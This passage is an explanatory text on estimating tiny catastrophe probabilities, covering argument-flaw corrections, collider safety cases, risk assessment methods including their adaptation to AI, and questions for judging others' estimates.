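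A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if papers in all journals received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, in which physicists calculated that the collider had a chance below 2 in a billion per year of creating a form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The calculation had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

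The safety case was flawed because it relied on the Earth having survived natural cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, so in this case correcting the flaw did not reveal a larger risk.

Some calculated probabilities are so small that the chance of an error in the calculation makes them almost meaningless. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, speaking about particle experiments, mentioned probabilities below 10^(−40). An arithmetic mistake is more likely than that, even after the work has been checked.

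Ord and colleagues answer several objections:

- An error could just as easily mean that the risk is lower. They reply that when the calculated risk is nearly zero, practically any other value is higher.
- Every argument might be flawed, so no evidence could ever be enough. They reply that independent arguments reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to fail. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in this way.
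- The reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel.
- Their own argument might be wrong. They reply that even a 10% chance of its being right would raise one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

These replies are good, but they don't support the number that Ord and colleagues admit is hardest to estimate, which is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example is only 2 in a billion, so almost all of the thousandfold increase came from the value assigned to it. A critic can also invent any number of disasters and give each a 1 in 1,000 chance. Ord and colleagues' argument is a strong reason not to take a tiny probability at face value, but anyone who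 proposes a particular larger one still has to describe a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen.

Doubt about the extrapolation also matters much less for larger risks. In the extinction example, a 1% doubt about the power law accounted for 97% of the estimate. Here, a 1% chance of a mechanism that adds 0.0025 a year raises the rate by only a tenth.

### Where the separate term can come from

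Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard. They found no single best method. More worryingly, they found that people often cite claims from poor versions of a method when better ones exist.

A causal model needs the right list of steps and a measurement for each, such as how often a disease arrives and how many people each patient infects. It usually goes wrong because it leaves something out. In an example from Ord and colleagues, physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The physicists were experts in a well-understood field and knew that lives were at stake, so an analyst modelling a new technology should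 expect to do worse.

Probabilistic risk assessment extends the event trees used for reactors to every accident path the analysts can find. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to general-purpose AI. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They rate each path's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

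Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder for AI than for a power station. Engineers can divide a power station into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network that way, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody listed. Broad probability bands reflect this uncertainty, but the range widens quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. If a path has three steps, each with a probability between 1% and 10%, the result lies anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. The written assumptions are probably more useful than the final score, because a critic can see which step to dispute.

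Experience with older technologies shows how much risk such assessments tend to miss. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) compares the total risk of several systems with the part that analysts knew about or had predicted.

| System | Total risk divided by known risk |
|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets, early launches | about 10 |
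| Nuclear reactors worldwide | 4 to 10 |
| Space Shuttle before its 25th flight | about 5 |
| Space Shuttle before its 87th flight | about 3 |
| Atlas rocket, early launches | about 3 |
| Delta rocket, developed from an earlier rocket | about 1 |

An analyst could use these ratios as a safety margin and multiply a new system's calculated risk by 3 or 10. *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018) does this more formally by adding a branch for unknown causes to the diagram of possible failures. If known causes give a 10% chance of failure and experience with similar systems suggests 30% overall, the new branch needs a probability of (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22%. This works for rockets because engineers have seen many of them fail. The ratios also come from systems that failed often enough to study, so they are a poor guide to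 a mechanism that has never operated.

Expert judgement is quick and can cover anything, but it needs experts who have had feedback on similar predictions. In 1982 one firm used engineering judgement to estimate the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another firm relied more on data and estimated about 1 in 35. In a model built after both Shuttle disasters, the risk on the first flight was about 1 in 12.

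Estimates of unprecedented risks depend heavily on what the expert compares them with. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that AI more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070, using comparisons including species that died out after humans arrived, earlier inventions and product recalls. Different ways of combining these comparisons gave estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff also tried extrapolating from existing AI incidents, and called the result a "tenuous and poor fit".

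An upper bound doesn't require estimating p or r. It requires either a long enough record or a natural process that has already produced the same conditions many times, as cosmic rays have for colliders. A bound based on a natural process fails if that process differs in an important way. For instance, debris from a cosmic ray collision moves very fast, while debris from two colliding beams could be slow enough to interact with the Earth. A bound can also be too high to help a regulator. For the invented record it is 0.075 a year, which would justify almost any safeguard.

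For most new mechanisms, the best approach is probably to write down a causal path, measure the early steps that can be measured, and ask experts only about the rest. If nobody can measure any step, the analyst should give the regulator the bound and the value of p at which the decision changes, rather than an estimate of p.

### Questions for judging someone else's estimate

- What exactly is the event, and over what period does the rate apply?
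- How many times larger is it than the largest event in the data?
- How much does the answer change with other thresholds and tail models, and did the analyst publish those results?
- Could the smaller events have become the catastrophe, and by what path?
- How large is the term for mechanisms absent from the data, and where did it come from? (If there isn't one, the analyst has set it to zero.)
- What could someone observe in the next few years that would change the estimate?
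- Would the decision be different if the separate term were ten times larger or smaller?
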